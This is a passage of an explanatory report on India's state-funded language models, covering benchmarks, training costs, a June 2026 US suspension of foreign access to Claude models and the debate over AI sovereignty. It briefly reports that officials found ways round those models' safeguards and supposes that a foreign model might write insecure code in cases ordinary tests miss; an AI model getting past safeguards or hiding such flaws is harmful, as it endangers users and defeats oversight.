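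The training data came to 22.1 trillion tokens. About 3.5 trillion of these, or 16%, were in Indian languages, compared with 4.3 trillion tokens of code. That share is well below the 25% that BharatGen had adopted as a principle in the Param-1 paper. BharatGen also collects Indian material itself, under the name Bharat Data Sagar, but the model card does not show how much of the training text came from it.

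BharatGen trained Param2 for 24 days on Nvidia H100 chips with Nvidia's NeMo software. The card lists "576 GPU hours", but that is just 24 days in hours. The real figure can be worked out from the electricity estimate of 258,048 kWh. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kW, and the card adds 25% for other equipment, so

258,048 ÷ (576 × 0.7 × 1.25) = 512 chips,

the same number that BharatGen used for Param-1. The run therefore took about 2.9 lakh GPU hours. At the tender price of ₹139 an hour that would cost about ₹4 crore, or 0.4% of BharatGen's award. Experiments, data and staff cost extra, but the award was clearly meant for much larger models than this one.

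The card compares Param2 with four foreign models. These are its results against the two strongest:

| Test | Param2 17B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 57.8 | 73.1 | 66.4 |
| MMLU (Hindi) | 59.2 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| ARC Challenge (science, ten Indian languages) | 36.4 | 23.6 | 31.6 |
| SANSKRITI (Indian culture) | 66.5 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.3 | 87.9 | 36.5 |
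| HumanEval (short programs) | 36.6 | 26.2 | 24.4 |

Param2 appears to be well ahead in Indian languages and behind on general knowledge in English. But the test was unfair to its rivals, because BharatGen switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b relies on. When Soket AI tested gpt-oss-20b, the model scored 93.6 on GSM8K (mathematics) and 90.9 on HumanEval (programming). Param2's lead in those two subjects therefore means very little, and its lead in Indian languages could also shrink in a fairer test. Strangely, Param2 also scores higher on MMLU in Hindi than in English, while the other models score at least 16 points lower in Hindi.

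Independent tests of Param2's answers are hard to find. Soket included it in a speed comparison but not in its headline quality scores.

BharatGen warns in its model card that the model has no guardrails, has had no safety alignment and may produce harmful or biased text. It calls the model "Not Production-Ready" and tells organisations to add their own filters and tests. BharatGen is more candid than Sarvam is in its model card, but it is a publicly funded lab that released a model before doing the safety work.

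On the government's AIKosh site, BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) carries a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. When BharatGen launched, the Department of Science and Technology said its models would let start-ups build applications quickly and cheaply. Under this licence, start-ups can experiment with Param2 but can't sell products that use it, though they can sell products that use Sarvam's models.

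### BharatGen's other models, and who uses them

BharatGen has also released Shrutam-2, which turns speech into text, and Sooktam-2, which turns text into speech. Each works in 12 languages. It has adapted Param-1 for farming, finance, law and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine.

BharatGen's newest model, Patram 1.5, came out on 26 November 2026 and reads documents such as bank forms and medical records. *BharatGen's Patram 1.5 Is a 7B AI That Reads India's Documents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model treats each page as an image, so it can use stamps, signatures and layout, and that it flags fields it can't read instead of guessing. That would be very useful in a bank or hospital if it works reliably. BharatGen ran 49 tests, 15 of them its own, but had not yet published its technical report.

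Patram 1.5 combines an image encoder from Google with Olmo 3, an American open language model. Kanchwala had reported earlier in the month that BharatGen describes its models, including the Patram line, as built from scratch. That description does not fit the new version. Patram 1.5 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and runs on a single GPU, so it may well suit a hospital better than a weaker model of purely Indian origin.

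There is little evidence of use. The main public example is MahaGPT, in the state of Maharashtra, which seems to have no published user numbers. In mid-2026, BharatGen's Hugging Face page listed about 37,600 downloads of Param2 in a month, but automated systems can account for many of these. The finance model had 392 downloads and the legal model had 17. On AIKosh, Param2 had only 94 downloads.

### Soket AI

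Soket AI, a start-up in Bengaluru with about 20 staff, has not yet released the 120-billion-parameter model it proposed. Its first release under the mission is a smaller model, EKA-1. The IndiaAI Mission announced EKA-1 on 3 November 2026, and Soket had published the weights by the start of December.

Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* describes a model that has 26.3 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. In a standard language model, attention layers look back over all the earlier text, so each new token takes longer to produce as the text grows. EKA-1 has only six such layers. Another 23 use a method called Mamba-2, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, and the remaining 23 hold the experts, sub-networks of which only some run for each token. Soket found that the time per token rose by only 23% as answers grew from about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. At 64,000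 tokens, EKA-1 produced text about three times as fast as Sarvam's 30B model.

Soket also reports that its tokenizer uses 5% fewer tokens than Sarvam's on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026) says the model covers more than 100 Indian and international languages, but according to the technical report, it covers 39 human languages and 100 programming languages.

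Soket compared EKA-1 with seven open models of similar size, including these:

| Test | EKA-1 | Sarvam 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 80.5 | 69.9 | 74.3 | 89.4 |
| MILU (Indian exams) | 49.9 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 69.6 |
| XQuAD-IN (reading, Indian languages) | 86.0 | 62.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.6 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 94.5 |
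| HumanEval (short programs) | 95.1 | 84.8 | 90.9 | 34.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 89.9 | 92.6 | 91.5 | 95.5 |

EKA-1 beats Sarvam's 30B model on knowledge and reading but is well behind Google's Gemma 4 on nearly everything. Soket highlights EKA-1's first place on HumanEval, but there is reason to doubt that result. Gemma scored 34.8 on HumanEval and 95.5 on MBPP, which tests much the same skill, so its HumanEval answers were probably not read properly. On MBPP, EKA-1 came sixth of eight. It came last at following instructions, though this may improve, since Soket had not finished reinforcement learning. Still, these are good results for such a small team.

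The final training run took 794,000 GPU hours. Pretraining on 6.5 trillion tokens needs about 1.4 × 10²³ operations by the formula used for Sarvam's models, so Soket got only about 5% of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with roughly 30% for Param2. The design of Soket's model saves computation when people use it, but its training seems to have been inefficient.

Safety results for EKA-1 will follow when reinforcement learning is complete, according to the Soket AI report. As with Param2, the weights came out before the safety results. This matters more for EKA-1 because Soket is aiming it at banking, cybersecurity and defence.

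In December Soket announced a first funding round of $27 million. The IndiaAI Mission led the round and Bajaj Finance was among the private backers, according to Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026). CFi.CN, a Chinese financial site, reports in *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026) that about $21 million of this was computing and storage, and the rest, around $6 million, was cash. It also reports that Soket spent two years looking for venture capital to build a foundation model, with little success, and still has no paying customers. Soket now plans to release the 120-billion-parameter model in early 2027 and to attempt a trillion parameters later that year.

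### Gnani.ai

Gnani.ai does not appear to have released the 14-billion-parameter voice model it proposed. Its 30-billion-parameter text model, included in the October 2026 comparison in the previous section, beat Sarvam's 30B on science questions but was the worst of the seven at answering in the right language and script. The government chose Gnani.ai for its speech technology, which these results do little to measure.

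### Gan AI and Chariot

A company called Chariot now seems to hold Gan AI's place in the programme. The government's first four choices included Gan AI but not Chariot, yet IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) counts Chariot among the first four. Suvrat Bhooshan, who also founded Gan AI, co-founded Chariot in 2026, a year after that selection. The place was most likely transferred from Gan AI to Chariot, although the launch coverage does not mention a transfer.

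Chariot-1, launched on 26 November 2026, is much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model Gan AI had proposed. Its language model comes in sizes of 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters, according to Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*. A separate model generates speech in English and ten Indian languages.

Its most interesting idea is IndicShift, a shared alphabet for Indian scripts. Many of these scripts have different shapes for the same sounds, so a model normally has to learn related words in Hindi and Bengali separately. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 letters, so the model can use these similarities. Chariot reports that this improves performance in Indian languages by 5–8% with the same amount of computing, without reducing performance in English or code. It also reports up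 to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokenizer, but Sarvam's or Soket's would have been a harder comparison. Chariot trained the three model sizes together, which it says was 62% faster than training each separately.

The launch coverage gives no scores comparing the language model with its rivals, so its quality is unknown. In October Chariot said its live transcription model was more accurate than every rival it tested, including Google's, in the ten most spoken Indian languages. Outsiders have yet to check that claim, which comes from a company announcement in Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026).

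### The remaining builders

Of the other companies selected in September 2025, ZenteiQ has the clearest release. Its Dhīr models, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, cover English and ten Indian languages and can run on a phone without an internet connection. Webindia123 reports that ZenteiQ trained them from scratch, though on Google's AI chips in Google's cloud, and released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) lists defence, government, factories and schools as intended users, especially in places with poor connections, but gives no test results. Avataar AI has announced plans for video generation, but neither it nor GenLoop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics or Tech Mahindra Makers Lab has a confirmed open release of a model built under the mission. The government has not clearly named the builders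 behind the proposals it added by July 2026, so it is not possible to check what they have released.

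## Should India build its own large language models?

Indian developers can now train usable models on modest budgets, but the best still trail foreign models that anyone in India can download for free. People disagree about whether the government should keep paying for more Indian models. Some worry mainly about a foreign government cutting India off, some about Indian languages, and some about what else the money could buy.

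In Delhi in June 2023, before the programme began, Rajan Anandan, an investor at Peak XV Partners, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build a serious foundation model. Altman said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training such models, but that it was such a team's job to try anyway. In Delhi again in February 2025, he said people had taken the remark out of context, that such models were expensive but within reach, and that India should be a leader in AI. He had a commercial interest both times, first in discouraging rivals and later in pleasing the government of OpenAI's second-largest market. Sarvam's experience fits both halves of his 2023 answer. It built a working model on a computing bill of just under $30 million, but that model is far less capable than OpenAI's best.

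### Dependence and the June 2026 cut-off

Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan made the broadest case for building Indian models in a speech at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026. He said India risks becoming a "digital colony" because it now exports data and imports intelligence, much as it exported cotton and imported cloth a century ago. In his account, reported in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), a user's query leaves the country, the foreign company trains on it, and the improved model attracts more users.

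This applies more to free chatbots than to business services, since the large American companies generally don't train on business customers' data by default. The argument is also mainly about where models run, because an Indian company that runs a foreign open-weight model on its own servers sends no data to the developer.

The risk of losing access is harder to dismiss, because foreign users have already lost it once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to IANS's *Anthropic pauses foreign access to advanced AI models over US directive* (2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks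 foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

Tejasvi Surya, an MP from the governing party, said there was "simply no alternative" to sovereign AI, according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal for a fund of ₹50,000 crore a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year outlay. Others wanted India to make more use of open models, including Chinese ones.

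The government also turned to diplomacy. S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY and its most senior civil servant, told reporters in Washington that India could not have "abrupt cutoffs" in technology it was building into public services. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that American officials assured him access would not be an issue for "trusted partners". The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

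The danger of a cut-off is real, but an Indian model would not have made up for the loss in June. Sarvam's 105B model was far weaker than the models Indians had lost, and stronger open-weight models were available. To keep a service running through a cut-off, India needs a copy of a good model's weights, from any country, and enough chips to run the model.

Training its own models matters more to India if it is cut off from foreign ones for years. Chinese companies could stop releasing their weights at any time. India's existing copies would still work but would fall behind newer models, and India would then need people who could build the next version. Srinivasan (2026) sets a standard that fits this risk in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, arguing that India must ensure nobody can cut off its AI, even if it does not build the best models.

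### Languages and skills

Raghavan also argues that AI for India must be native to Indian languages and work mainly by voice. He said almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language. He conceded that foreign models have improved. In independent tests, Sarvam's only clear lead over Google's Gemma 4 was in keeping to the right language and script.

The case is stronger for speech, and for languages like Santali that offer foreign companies few paying customers. But these languages lack text and recordings most of all. The government could pay for those directly and publish them for every developer to use. If it pays for models instead, it should at least ask how much of the training goes to the smaller languages, which Sarvam has not disclosed.

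Another argument for building is that engineers learn to train large models only by doing it. DeepSeek and others have published their methods, but a team still has to learn how to clean trillions of tokens, keep thousands of chips in use and spot a run that is going wrong. Soket's training run was inefficient, which suggests there is a lot to learn.

Krishnan made a related point on 12 June, the day of the American order, when Avataar AI launched Varya, a video model with 14 billion parameters. The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) quotes him calling it an answer to people who say such efforts cannot succeed in India. Varya shows that an Indian team can build a video model, but not that the model is worth what it cost. Teams can learn most of these skills on medium-sized models, so developing skills is a better reason to fund several training runs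 than a single run for a trillion-parameter model. The country benefits only if the engineers stay or share what they learn.

### The case for using other countries' models

The best-known opponent of building large models is Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the IT company Infosys and was the first head of the Aadhaar authority. At a Meta event in Bengaluru in October 2024, he said India should leave large models to "the big boys" in Silicon Valley, use those models to create synthetic data, and quickly train small models for Indian needs. He does support technology for Indian languages, and he and his wife, Rohini, funded a centre at AI4Bharat, the lab that both of Sarvam's founders had worked with.

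The June cut-off did not change his mind. In August 2026 he argued that infrastructure, including larger models, chips and data centres, eventually becomes a commodity, and that profit then moves to applications. India could become the "AI use-case capital of the world", according to Prokerala's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). In October he added that nobody can contain the technology and that AI will have many suppliers instead of one winner, as Prokerala's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026) reports.

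Nilekani is probably right about the uses he has in mind. A service that advises farmers or helps pupils with homework can switch to the second-best model and lose little. In June other suppliers remained, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. His argument is weaker where the newest model matters, as it may when defending a power grid against attackers who already have it. Competition keeps prices down, but it doesn't stop a government from withholding a model for security reasons.

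Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, proposes a different response to the cut-off. He argues that India lacks the computing power and the chip industry to match the best models, and that trying would draw money away from its real strength, its market. He cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. He writes that no large AI company can ignore so many customers, so India can bargain for reliable access.

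That gives India influence over companies, but a government cut off access in June. India lost access even though it was, according to Stan, already Anthropic's second-largest market. The size of the market may still have helped Krishnan get his assurance. That assurance will be tested only if Washington again has a security reason to cut off access.

### Smaller models, or a wider industry?

Rishi Bal, BharatGen's chief executive, takes the middle position that India should build models, but that smaller, specialised ones are enough. A hospital that needs to read handwritten forms does not need a model that can also prove theorems. A small model is also cheaper to train and can run on the hospital's own hardware. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, moved towards this view in 2025.

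Raghavan replies that small models can't do the work in coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and additive manufacturing that Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model is for. BharatGen's small models also relied on foreign ones, so Bal's approach works best while foreign developers keep publishing their weights. BharatGen seems to have hedged, since its government award also covers models of up to a trillion parameters.

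Others object more to how the government divides its money than to the models. The physicist Nishant Sahdev wants the state to prioritise data and researchers over computing power for a few companies. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that foundation models are a legitimate priority but argue that subsidising a few favoured companies can't create an industry. They want the state to support many small experiments in chips, data, applications and security, including ones that fail, and they distrust committees that ration GPUs.

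Their main example is security. Underground markets have begun selling prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte. Some of this material reveals passwords or the addresses of banks' core systems. India has no mature security standard for companies that run AI models and few start-ups that test them.

Researchers, students and fellows received less than 1% of the subsidy. Defenders of concentrated funding usually argue that a large training run can't be split among many small teams, but this doesn't explain why the researchers, students and fellows got so little. The government could double their share for about ₹10 crore, roughly 1% of what it has committed to the model builders, and many of the mission's chips seem to have been idle.

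### The Token Factory dispute

On the day Raghavan gave his "digital colony" speech, his company, Sarvam, opened Token Factory, which sells access to Chinese models. Customers connect their software to it once, choose a model and pay by the token. Sarvam runs the models on GPUs in India and stores parts of earlier prompts to avoid processing them again.

Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists seven models: Sarvam 105B, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and five Chinese models (two versions of DeepSeek, two of Z.ai's GLM, and Moonshot AI's Kimi). The news agency ANI also names Alibaba as a supplier. One Alibaba model would bring the total to eight, of which six would be Chinese and only one Sarvam's.

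Critics online accused Sarvam of betraying its purpose, because the government had subsidised it to make India less dependent on foreign technology and it was now selling that technology. Sarvam's other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, replied that the company had used subsidised GPUs to train the 105B model and served other developers' models on GPUs it had "privately procured, without any government support". In an interview for Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), he said that selling tokens helps fund the expensive work of building models. Raghavan added that the service keeps Indian users' data in the country.

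Krishnan backed Sarvam on 25 November. *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026), an ANI report carried by webindia123, quotes him as saying that the ministry does "not see any misuse" of the mission's support. He said that AI companies need revenue and that other start-ups had approached the ministry with similar services. Government departments themselves use open-weight models so that data does not leave the country. He also said the ministry was still supporting Sarvam's work on a trillion-parameter model.

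The Hindi daily Amar Ujala called this a "clean chit", or full clearance, in the headline of *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Krishnan was more careful, basing his view on "what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience of the service. He did not mention an audit. Sarvam's account is plausible, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked which chips run which models.

The chips are separate, but by paying 40% of the training bill, the government left Sarvam with more of its investors' money for everything else, including Token Factory. Almost any business subsidy has this effect, and it isn't misuse. The government helped pay for an Indian model, and Sarvam delivered one with open weights. If the state receives its expected 1–2% stake in Sarvam, it will also own a small part of Token Factory.

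The commercial argument looks stronger. Sarvam says it serves more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. Kumar puts India's total use at a few trillion a day, most of it imported. If Sarvam charged the same for DeepSeek as for its own 105B model, and users sent three input tokens for every output token, 450 billion tokens would bring in about ₹62 lakh a day, or ₹226 crore a year. That is close to the full bill for its six-month training booking. Actual revenue could be much lower, since providers often charge less for stored prompts, and running the chips will use up a large part of it.

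Sarvam has not published a comparable sales figure for its own model. If customers choose DeepSeek even on Sarvam's platform, the company may find it more profitable to host other companies' models than to train its own. The ministry could guard against this by tying further support to milestones for the trillion-parameter model, as the original call already allows.

### What does "sovereign" mean?

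Both sides in the dispute used the word "sovereign" for several different things. The table separates five of them.

| | Sarvam 105B, run in India | Chinese open-weight model, run in India | Foreign model, reached over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the data stay in India? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Does an Indian company own the GPUs? | Probably | Probably | No |
| Did an Indian company train the model? | Yes | No | No |
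| Can Indian users change it? | Yes | Yes, within its licence | Only as far as the provider allows |
| Does an Indian company make the chips? | No | No | No |

The entries for GPU ownership are uncertain because Kumar's word "procured" could mean that Sarvam bought the chips or that it rents them.

The first two columns differ mainly in who trained the model, and the mission's subsidy pays for that difference. Anyone can adapt a copy of DeepSeek, but its developer decides what goes into the next version. Users also can't easily inspect what the model learned. It may repeat Beijing's position on a disputed border, or write insecure code in cases that ordinary tests miss, and hosting it in India removes neither risk. Sarvam knows what it trained its model on and can train it again, but outsiders have to trust Sarvam on this because it hasn't released the data.

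An Indian model does not guarantee the other items in the table either. Vultr, an American cloud company, publishes instructions for running Sarvam 105B on Nvidia chips. An Indian business that ran the model in an American data centre would be sending its data abroad.

Sarvam AI advertises its platform as "sovereign by design" and says it is developed and operated entirely in India. But NVIDIA supplied the chips, the networking, much of the software and some datasets. The United States could restrict these too. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to India and many other countries, then dropped it in May. A chip ban would do damage more slowly than the June order did, because chips already in India would keep working, but it would eventually hold back both Indian models and Chinese models hosted in India.

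The government may soon have to choose between these meanings. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that officials may tell critical departments, such as defence, to avoid frontier models from non-Indian companies altogether. Taken literally, this advice would rule out DeepSeek even on an Indian server, although Krishnan praises open-weight models for keeping data in the country. The status of Patram 1.5 would also be unclear, since BharatGen built it from American parts.

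One official told the newspaper that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not say how this was measured. That claim is hard to reconcile with the low score Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam's February model. A defence department that accepts only Indian models would avoid some hidden risks in foreign ones, but for now it would probably have to use a weaker model. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task, so the department would do better to test both kinds of model on its own work than to apply one rule to everything.
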